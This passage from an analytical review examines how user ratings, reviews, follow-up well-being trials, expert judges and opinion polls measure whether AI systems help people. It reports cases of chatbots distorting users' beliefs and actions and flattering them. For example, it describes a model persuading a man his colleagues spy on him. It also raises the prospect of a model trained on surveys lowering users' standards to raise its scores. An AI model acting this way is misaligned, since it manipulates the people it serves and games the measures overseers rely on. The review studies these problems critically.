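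The analysis covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reported severe potential to distort users' beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, their value judgements in about one in 2,100 and their actions in about one in 6,000. Flagged conversations made up about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development.

### How users rated the flagged conversations

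For the ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The researchers ran the same classifier on this sample and compared each flagged group's thumbs-up rate with the overall rate of 79.8%.

| What was distorted | Distortion was possible | Distortion seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
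| Value judgements | above average | well below average |
| Actions | above average | well below average |

The results in the middle column are not very surprising, since someone who wants a verdict on her husband and gets one has reason to be pleased. Anthropic points out that users in these conversations mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answers.

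The right-hand column suggests which harms users can notice. Suppose a woman sends her sister a message that Claude wrote, and the sister stops speaking to her. The woman can see the result and connect it with the message. Some users in this position wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition, or that the message "wasn't me". But if Claude persuades a man that his colleagues are spying on him, he will think Claude was right for as long as he holds that belief. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, even though the consequences included lost money and broken relationships.

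Part of this contrast follows from how the classifier recognised each kind of harm. It often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and someone who has told a chatbot that she regrets its advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. It identified distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are compliments. The low and high ratings therefore partly reflect what the users already wrote. They do not show how people rate advice that harmed them in ways they never mentioned.

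The ratings also could not capture harm that came later, because the researchers analysed each conversation only up to the message that the user rated. If the woman had clicked thumbs-up when she read the draft and had sent it the next day, the record would show only that she was satisfied. To catch such cases, researchers have to contact people again later, as they do in follow-up surveys of well-being.

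The figure for distorted value judgements is probably the least certain of the six. The classifier found no cases in the 1.5 million conversations from December, so the rated conversations probably contained few.

### What the comparison can't settle

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the raters are self-selected. Rating a conversation also shares its text with Anthropic, which might discourage some people from rating their most personal conversations, where flagged ones are most common.

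The researchers also treat each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation. A user who clicks thumbs-up after forty exchanges may be responding to the last reply or to Claude's patience, and the rating doesn't show what she thought of the flagged part.

For training, the most important limitation is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who discuss personal problems with a chatbot may give high ratings whatever it tells them. Flagged conversations would then score above average even if each user would have preferred a reply that left more of the thinking to them. The researchers checked one version of this objection, that people discussing their relationships are easier to please than programmers with a bug, and found the same pattern within every subject area.

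The thumbs-up rate also rose during the study, from 77% until April 2025 to 83% from May onwards, based on monthly figures that Sharma and colleagues report. Flagged conversations became more common over the same period. If they were twice as common in the later months, and users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same months, their thumbs-up rate would be 80.7%, about a point above the overall average, even if no one preferred them. Comparing conversations only with others from the same month would remove this effect.

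The researchers draw a more modest conclusion, which most of these objections don't undermine. If users noticed and disliked disempowerment potential, they should have rated the flagged conversations worse than the rest, and they did not.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a revealed preference by checking whether a topic became more popular in months when more of its conversations had disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But the data covered only about 14 months, and any two quantities that both rise steadily over that period will correlate strongly. They add that the positive correlations could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, provided they disliked it less in some than in others.

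### A preference model on 360 prompts

If users reward such conversations, a preference model that developers use in training might do the same. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each under normal conditions, and Opus judged whether each reply was disempowering.

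The test, best-of-N sampling, takes N of the replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. As N grows, the scores have more influence on which reply is kept. Suppose 40% of the replies to a prompt are disempowering and N is 4. A scorer that always ranked disempowering replies lowest would select one only if all four were disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴ ≈ 3% of the time. A scorer that always ranked them highest would select one whenever at least one of the four was disempowering, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the time. If the scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would stay at 40%.

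The real preference model came close to the last case: the rate of disempowering replies changed little as N increased. This is better than one would expect from the thumbs ratings, but it also means that training on this model's scores would do little to reduce disempowerment. The prompts were written to provoke bad replies, so the rates don't show how common such replies are in ordinary conversations.

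A flat average can hide strong but opposite preferences on different prompts, and the researchers give examples in which the disempowering reply scored higher. In one, a user has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten, and asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating first and then returning to the report. The reply that phrases this as a set of orders scored 0.838, while the one that says the user knows her situation best and asks what seems more doable scored −0.139.

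The first reply seems harmless. The user is tired and hungry, the decision is trivial, and she has asked someone else to make it. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer, and say that deference is not disempowering in itself. They also found that their grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with identical advice only because one added a phrase like "you know best", and sometimes did so where they could see no difference. Random errors of the second kind would make a push in either direction harder to detect, so the preference model may be less neutral than it appears.

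### What people think a thumb means

A thumbs-down has so far stood for dissatisfaction of any kind. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined what people think the buttons are for. Working with the online marketplace eBay, they inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which let users give feedback. They then designed a feedback form and tested it with 13 eBay users. Each user imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive response, and showed the researchers how they would report it to eBay.

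People who received an unhelpful or irrelevant response used the thumbs right away. Some of those with a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful response, did not use them at first. They saw the thumbs as a way of voting and looked in the menus for a proper reporting option, or wanted to raise the problem with the chatbot itself. If users generally behave this way, the share of thumbs-down ratings mainly measures unhelpfulness, and it could fall while harmful responses became more common.

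Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single piece of generated text, some thought they were rating that text and others thought they were rating the feature as a whole. Interpretations varied more when a response combined text with recommended products. The same doubt applies to the Claude ratings, because users click beside one response and the researchers count the click as a rating of the conversation.

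After a user clicks a thumb, many products show a list of reasons to choose from. The lists that Frik and colleagues inspected always covered quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put those options a level further down. A user who doesn't see bias on the list may not realise that the company wants to hear about it.

Adding the option did not work well either. Some participants could not think how "Stereotyping or bias" would apply to a shopping site, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a single option, "Offensive or biased". A single option makes the form easier to use, but it makes the answers a less useful measure of fairness, because the company can no longer count complaints about bias separately from complaints about bad language. A woman who suspects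 that an assistant shows her worse offers than it shows men would have to tick the same box as someone who objected to a swear word, and explain her complaint in the comments.

The researchers would keep the thumbs as the main button, since participants mostly liked the alternatives less. Participants found a five-star scale too finely graded, and some could not tell how a flag differed from a thumbs-down. But the researchers advise companies to add a separate "Report a problem" option for people who do not think a thumbs-down is serious enough. They also advise against labelling the thumbs "Helpful" and "Not helpful", which could steer users away from reporting anything else. If companies add the report option, anyone judging a system by its feedback would need to read the reports along with the ratings.

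The study's 13 participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and they were reacting to imagined problems. The study can therefore show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are. People who confide in a chatbot every day may use its rating buttons differently.

### Reviews of AI products

Users can explain their opinions in a written review, which a thumbs rating doesn't let them do. In *Do Ethical AI Principles Matter to Users?*, Pasch and Cha (2025) analysed more than 100,000 reviews of AI products on G2, a business software review website, to find out whether satisfied users also spoke well of a product's ethics.

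They took their list of ethical qualities from the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which names seven:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Pasch and Cha used language models to estimate how positively reviewers wrote about each of seven qualities, and found that all seven estimates were positively associated with the reviewers' satisfaction. The association was stronger among non-technical users than technical ones, and stronger for finished applications than for AI development platforms. Technical users more often discussed topics such as transparency and data governance, while non-technical users emphasised human agency and the good of society.

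Pasch and Cha take the results as evidence that ethical design matters to users. It may, but a general liking for a product could produce the same correlations through the halo effect. Suppose that how much a reviewer likes a product correlates at 0.8 with the score she gives it and at 0.6 with how warmly she writes about its fairness, and that nothing else connects the score with the remarks about fairness. The score and the remarks will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even if she knows nothing about how the product treats different groups. The same reasoning applies to the other six qualities, so all seven would be associated with satisfaction.

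An earlier study of reviews from the same site gives some reason to doubt that liking explains everything. Pasch and Ha (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction and User Satisfaction*, examined 108,998 reviews of 249 AI products. G2 asks reviewers what they like and what they dislike in separate boxes, so the researchers could tell praise from criticism by where it appeared. They studied seven qualities of design rather than ethics. Only four were positively associated with satisfaction: adaptability, customisation, recovery from errors, and privacy and security. If liking a product affected every remark equally, the other three should also have been positively associated with satisfaction.

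But one of those three was reliability, and it would be strange if business users did not care whether their software worked consistently. More likely, the method was poor at detecting remarks about reliability. Another was explainability, a category that included transparency, and Pasch and Cha did find that transparency was associated with satisfaction. The results evidently depend a good deal on how researchers turn the text into numbers.

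The stronger association among non-technical users may arise because they care more about ethics, or because they know less about how a product works and so rely on their overall impression when they write about its transparency or fairness. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure how positively each reviewer writes about something with no ethical content, such as the look of the menus, and check whether ethics and satisfaction are still associated among reviewers who are equally positive about it. A better test would be to audit some of the products and check whether the fairer ones receive more praise for fairness.

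App reviews raise the same question of cause and effect. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026) covers 176,658 reviews that mention AI. Reviews that expressed only benefits had ratings 1.77 standard deviations higher than those that expressed only concerns. The concerns may have lowered the ratings, or people who already disliked an app may have looked for things to complain about. Most reviewers also had strong feelings, with 45% of the reviews strongly positive and 32% strongly negative.

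For fairness, who the reviewers are matters even more than how they feel. G2 reviewers mostly use the software at work. A recruiter who reviews a program for screening job applications can say whether it saves her time, and she may call it fair because its shortlists look sensible to her. The applicants it rejected are not customers, so their opinions are missing, just as a bank's survey of its borrowers leaves out the people it refused loans.

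## Follow-up surveys of well-being after AI use

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating comes too early to show whether advice about a job or a marriage was good, so some researchers go back to users days or weeks later and ask how they are. The answers can show whether the AI system benefited them, if the researchers also know how those users would have fared without it.

### How well-being questionnaires work

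The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the ratings are added up to give a score from 5 to 35. Respondents decide for themselves what a good life is.

The PERMA Profiler, published by Julie Butler and Margaret Kern in 2016, gives a separate score for each of the five elements in its name: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Respondents answer three questions about each element on a scale from 0 to 10. If an AI coach helps a man finish his novel but takes up the evenings he used to spend with friends, his accomplishment score may rise and his relationships score fall while his overall life satisfaction stays the same.

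### What a control group adds

A chatbot user's score of 25 out of 35 for life satisfaction is almost no evidence about the chatbot. She may be naturally cheerful or tend to choose high numbers. Comparing her scores from before and after she uses the chatbot removes these influences if they are stable, but her life may have changed for other reasons in the meantime. People often ask for advice when things are at their worst, and many would have recovered anyway.

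A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the advice:

change in the advice group = effect of the advice + effect of everything else

change in the control group = effect of everything else

"Everything else" includes the season, the experience of answering the same questions twice and the wish to please researchers. With random assignment, these should affect both groups about equally, so subtracting the change without advice from the change with it leaves the effect of the advice. If life satisfaction rises by 1.5 points with advice and by 1.2 without it, the estimated effect is 0.3 points. Subtraction also cancels out overstated happiness if both groups overstate it equally, but it cannot remove a bias that the advice causes, for example if people who have spent 20 minutes on their problems feel obliged to report progress.

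### Personal advice or a chat about hobbies

In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a trial of this kind in which 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control, discussed a hobby or interest. Across the eight groups, the researchers varied whether they told the model to emphasise safety, whether they told it to give specific, actionable advice, and whether it could see personal information about the user.

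Participants filled in well-being questionnaires before the chat, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the 90 items, which covered subjects such as mood, physical symptoms, work and social life, into one score. The table compares the eight advice groups with the control group. The well-being figures are differences in how much the score changed, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1.

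| Outcome | Advice groups compared with control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the AI's advice | +16 percentage points | 10 to 22 |
| Well-being right after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or wanted to seem diligent. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

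The immediate drop of 0.09 could have arisen because a pleasant chat about hobbies cheered up the control group, as Luettgau and colleagues think it did, rather than because discussing a problem made people feel worse than before. By the follow-up, the gap had almost disappeared. The interval is narrow enough that an average benefit of more than 0.04 standard deviations over the hobby chat is unlikely.

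Immediately after the chat, participants also rated how safe, concrete, surprising and valuable the advice was and whether they intended to follow it. Intention was the best predictor of whether they later said they had followed the advice, and they were also slightly more likely to report following advice they had found surprising. Ratings of the advice's value did not improve the prediction, possibly because people who valued the advice also intended to follow it, and the statistical model already accounted for intention.

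The follow-up survey also asked more directly, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and their well-being had improved by 0.11 more. The control group showed the same one-point difference, and well-being in that group had improved by 0.17 more among followers than among non-followers, so these differences are not good evidence that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give researchers good news.

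Access to personal information slightly raised the share of people who followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and increased well-being at follow-up by 0.05. The groups given personalised advice still ended up no better off than the control group.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a chatbot's advice is better than nothing, or better than a friend's. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that measuring the harm from AI adoption requires comparing AI with whatever it replaces. The chatbot could be worse for someone who would otherwise have called her sister, but better for someone who would have lain awake worrying.

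The outcome measure was also very broad. If a chatbot persuades a man to see a physiotherapist about his knee, the knee may improve without much change in his answers to 90 items about his life in general. A question about the knee would be a more sensitive test of that advice.

An average can also hide rare harm. If 1% of users each lost one standard deviation of well-being, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect. Luettgau and colleagues therefore also checked individuals, using two-question screening tests for depression and anxiety. About 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse or crossed the threshold for a possible clinical problem, at similar rates in every group. The researchers had also installed a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies, so the trial was safer than ordinary use of GPT-4o.

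A longer study also found that feeling better during conversations with AI did not lead to better emotional health afterwards. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared relationship-seeking AI with AI that avoided relationships with users. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel more positive during conversations, but this benefit shrank with repetition. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People who had discussed emotional issues for the month had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics (−0.06).

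### Liking the prompts and feeling better

Like Luettgau and colleagues, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared groups, but in *Supporting Without Taking Over* they also checked whether the people who liked an AI's help most were the ones whose well-being improved most. They had 401 people spend at least 15 minutes writing a letter of thanks or describing things they were grateful for. Half the participants had an AI that suggested words to continue their sentences. The other half had one that asked questions, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby, and they could rate each question thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

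Only 110 people rated any questions. Those who gave a larger share of thumbs-ups also reported a better experience with the system (correlation 0.33). The share of thumbs-ups did not correlate significantly with changes in life satisfaction (0.07), the balance of positive over negative feelings (0.15), gratitude (−0.04) or moral elevation, which means feeling uplifted by others' goodness (−0.09).

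A study of 110 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27. The chance is lower when researchers correct for testing many correlations, as Bui and colleagues did. For the balance of feelings, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.33, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one with user experience. Participants also liked about 87% of the questions they rated, so the ratings varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The study therefore doesn't show that thumbs ratings track well-being, but it doesn't rule that out either.

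The comparison between the two kinds of AI gives some evidence on the other side. People rated the sentence-completing AI as more usable and pleasant than the questioning one, and it also did more to improve their mood right after use. However, people who used the questioning AI felt more strongly that the text was their own.

Bui and colleagues measured well-being straight after the writing, so only a later survey could show whether any benefit lasted. Average life satisfaction rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points across the four groups. Fifteen minutes of writing can hardly have improved anyone's circumstances, so people had probably begun to see their lives differently, which is the aim of gratitude exercises, or were simply in a better mood. The study also had no group that wrote without AI, so the AI may have contributed nothing to the rise.

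### Psychiatrists as judges

Experts might be able to tell which replies are good for users, even if users can't. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree. After a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and drinking. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

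The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 for how well the AI stated its limits to 0.295 for active listening. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. The correlation for all the ratings together was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or error.

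Averaging several raters improves reliability. The formula is the one for Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of items. For three psychiatrists,

3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) ≈ 0.52

which is only fair. Reaching 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for the question about the AI's limits. A developer could pay for that many. But Jafari and colleagues object that an average of incompatible views may correspond to no psychiatrist's idea of good care.

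The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that each had a coherent approach. The first mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. The second, whose scores averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made someone close the chat. The third, whose scores averaged 3.64, emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

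The psychiatrists' disagreement was clearest in their ratings of how well replies stated the AI's limits. The third psychiatrist wanted the AI to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the first gave a reply a 4, the third nearly always gave it a 2. More practice would not have resolved this, because they disagreed about what an AI ought to do.

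The explanation fits the harm ratings less well, because the third psychiatrist, the strictest rater on most other qualities, seems to have been the least worried about harm. Jafari and colleagues say that this psychiatrist saw the most potential for harm, citing average scores of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm questions, but 5 means no foreseeable harm in their rubric. Agreement on harm may also look poor partly because most replies were fairly safe. The intraclass correlation falls when the replies differ little in safety, even if the raters are only half a point apart.

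The study had three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that experts can disagree this much, but not that they usually do. Luettgau and colleagues also found low agreement among professionals they hired to grade the harmfulness of AI advice. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject.

Experts can recognise a reply that encourages suicide before anyone acts on it, whereas a follow-up survey can detect the harm only after it has happened, and only if the victim responds. But experts judge a reply without knowing what the user did next, and one of the psychiatrists said that there is no objective test for a good response.

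### Training on answers that arrive weeks later

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer an opt-in mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, the company would ask users who had agreed to take part how they were doing. It would use the answers to evaluate models at first, and to train them once researchers had validated the measures. The surveys could include the Satisfaction with Life Scale or the PERMA Profiler, along with questions about a particular decision, such as whether the user regretted it.

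Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a silent love interest is just busy. A comforting reply may please her each time, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. They suggest three ways to train a model to do better:

- reward features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective;
- train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward;
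- compare whole conversations and favour those that users later regret less.

The first is the cheapest, but researchers would have to show that the chosen features lead to better outcomes. The last uses the outcomes themselves, which are slow and expensive to collect.

Dropout can bias follow-up surveys. About 95% of the participants in the British trial returned, but the researchers paid them, and at a higher hourly rate for the follow-up. A company would get far fewer replies. If advice leaves half its users better off and half worse off, and 30% of the first group and 10% of the second answer the survey, three quarters of the answers will report an improvement. Randomly assigning users to two models helps only if similar people drop out of both. If one model drives its unhappiest users away, the survey misses their answers, so the company should compare response rates before it compares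 well-being.

Small effects make the proposal much less practical for training a model than for choosing between finished ones. The benefit of personalisation in the trial was 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two models, a company would need about 1,400 people per model if it had also surveyed them beforehand, and more than 6,000 if it had not. A company with millions of users could manage either. But which model a person used would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in the final scores, so one person's score is almost useless for judging a single conversation. To train on the scores, the company would also have to work out which of many replies had made the difference.

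### Changing standards and competing ideals

People's standards can shift between surveys. A woman who discusses her career with an AI may realise that she has been settling for too little, and then report lower satisfaction with the same job. A control group does not remove this shift, because the AI caused it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal. The AI group ended up less committed to their career plans. The AI may have undermined good plans or exposed bad ones, and either would lower the commitment score. Asking participants what they did next, and later whether they were glad of it, would help show which had happened.

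A model trained on survey answers could also learn to lower people's standards by persuading them that their lives are fine as they are, which would raise satisfaction scores without improving anything else. Compliments are less likely to raise delayed ratings than thumbs ratings, but Goodhart's law still applies, because training a model to raise delayed ratings can make them a worse measure of well-being.

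A paternalistic model pursues its idea of a user's good against her wishes. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The model would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, and users could overrule it. This answers much of the objection to paternalism, since a person who asks for a coach has agreed to some discomfort. Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people, such as a relative who never receives an apology because a chatbot has made the user less willing to repair a quarrel.

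Some philosophers identify well-being with pleasure, while the tradition that began with Aristotle identifies it with living well and developing one's capacities. Anderson and colleagues decline to choose between such theories, but a company has to choose a questionnaire, and that choice can determine which model scores higher. In the gratitude study, people reported a better balance of feelings with the sentence-completing AI, but felt more strongly that the words were their own with the questioning AI. Life satisfaction did not differ detectably between the two versions. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode is optimised for, so that users who care more about finding their own words than about their mood can choose accordingly.

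## Opinion polls on whether AI is fair and beneficial

Unlike follow-up surveys of people who have used an AI system, opinion polls also reach people who have never knowingly used one, including some whom an algorithm has turned down for a job or a loan. But most poll questions are about AI in general, which covers far more systems than any respondent could have seen in use.

### Five American polls

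*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent polls of American adults for the research website Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, in which pollsters choose whom to invite at random. Quinnipiac University phoned random numbers, and the others used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did in Pew's own panel.

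The table shows results from four of the five pollsters and from a separate Ipsos poll, described in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Gallup's figure for harm comes from Semafor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures come from its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and may be from a different survey round than the one Roser used. "Neither" includes people who chose a middle answer, were unsure or did not answer.

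| Pollster and question | Negative | Positive | Neither | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 39% | 85% |
| Gallup: does AI do more harm or more good? | nearly 40% | 9% | just over 50% | about 80% |
| Ipsos: what is AI's impact on society today? | 35% | 10% | 55% | 78% |
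| Annenberg: what will AI's impact on the United States be over the next decade? | 42% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac: will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in every row, and also in the fifth poll that Roser compared, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The size of the lead depends heavily on the question. Pew found almost six negative answers for each positive one, while Quinnipiac found fewer than two. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, and the last column suggests that people with favourable views are more likely to do so. The questions also differ in other ways, such as whether they concern feelings or effects, so the middle answer may not explain the whole difference.

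Polls can also show different trends. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, and Gallup concluded that the public had become less positive about AI. The share who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited rose only from 50% to 52%.

In Pew Research Center polls, concern about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Much of this rise is probably real, because nearly all of it came between 2022 and 2023, when Ipsos also found a sudden shift in attitudes, which it attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT. The 2021 figure may be low because Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognising speech, which may have made people think of harmless software.

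Some questions mention a worry that respondents might not have raised themselves. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But the figure is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is, since people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

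### What the margin of error covers

In October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Suppose a pollster gets this result from 1,000 people chosen by simple random sampling, which gives every adult the same chance of selection. The usual margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people is

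margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/1,000) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many samples like this one and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. Here the range is 61% to 67%.

Real polls usually have a larger margin of error than a simple random sample of the same size, because pollsters give some answers more weight than others to match the population. If weighting leaves 1,000 answers only as informative as 650 from a simple random sample, the margin grows to 3.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

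The "true figure" in this calculation is the share of all adults who would say "too fast" if asked the same question in the same way. Interviewing every adult would eliminate sampling error but still leave it unclear what they meant. One person may say "too fast" because she fears for her job, and another because he thinks the law can't keep up. The formula also does not account for wording, although the share of positive answers in the table ranges from 9% to 34%, a difference several times larger than the margin of error.

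### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Before Gallup added questions about AI to its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, it interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about how they understood the drafts. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants generally mentioned chatbots when asked what AI meant to them, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". A poll about "AI" is therefore poor evidence of what people think of the algorithms that decide on loans or bail.

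Defining AI did not necessarily help. Participants found it confusing to read that AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking. Gallup's final version instead lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools familiar in each country. This makes the subject clearer to respondents but narrows it to generative AI.

Gallup had also planned to ask whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried", but some interviewees felt both, so it replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about each feeling. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African described ChatGPT as his company's 15th employee, but feared that it would put other people out of work and might even kill us. Some participants were calm about their own prospects but worried about young workers. Others expected AI to improve but considered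 it dangerous now. The interviews suggested that people who had heard of AI but never used it could give reasoned answers, and Lau and Nugroho say they will keep checking whether this is true.

What respondents know limits what pollsters can ask them about fairness. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, said that her team would not use the term "algorithmic bias" with the general public. The team often includes a "Not sure" option, which about a fifth of respondents choose on some questions. Without that option, some of them would probably guess, and their guesses would look like opinions.

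### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. The New Zealand edition of the report, Ipsos (2026), gives the regional averages.

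| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately. In Asia-Pacific the figures add up to 116%, so on average at least 16% of people must have reported both. Pew's question would have put many of them in the middle category. Some of the difference between regions may come from how readily people agree with any statement, but that habit would raise both figures, so it can't explain why excitement exceeds nervousness in Asia and falls far short of it in North America.

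Two other international surveys, each covering 37 countries, were published within a week of each other in September 2026. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports Gallup's finding that optimism about AI outweighs concern. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that Pew found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Both results can be true even though they seem to conflict, since someone may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect it to put people out of work. A government asking whether the public considers AI beneficial could find support for either answer.

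### More specific questions

A pollster can reduce this ambiguity by naming a system, a use and the people affected. Instead of "Is AI good for society?", the pollster could ask, "Suppose a hospital uses a computer program to decide which patients see a specialist first. Compared with leaving the decision to doctors, would people like you wait longer, less time or about the same time, or are you not sure?" Respondents would then be comparing the same use with the same alternative. A second question could ask whether the program would treat patients of different races equally well, which covers one meaning of fairness without the technical term.

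Answers to specific questions would still be predictions by people who have never seen the program, so they could not replace a check of its decisions. Specific questions also take more interview time, and a pollster who asks about AI in hospitals learns little about opinions of AI in banks.

A pollster can measure the effect of a question's wording by randomly giving each half of the sample a different version. If each half has 500 people and about 64% agree with each version, the margin of error for the difference is about six percentage points. A larger gap would be good evidence that the wording changed the answers.

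### Moral ratings of 100 applications

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked about 100 specific applications of AI instead of AI in general. Half were personal, such as having a romantic relationship with a robot, and half were organisational, such as letting AI determine criminal sentences. The 589 participants came from an online platform and matched the American population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant judged 12 applications, so about 70 people judged each application.

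Participants first ticked which of five qualities applied to an application: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. The researchers had chosen these five from 12 candidates after a pilot study with 120 people. Participants then rated how acceptable the application was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

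The researchers used the share of people who ticked each quality to predict an application's average acceptability. For organisational uses, their regression gives

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

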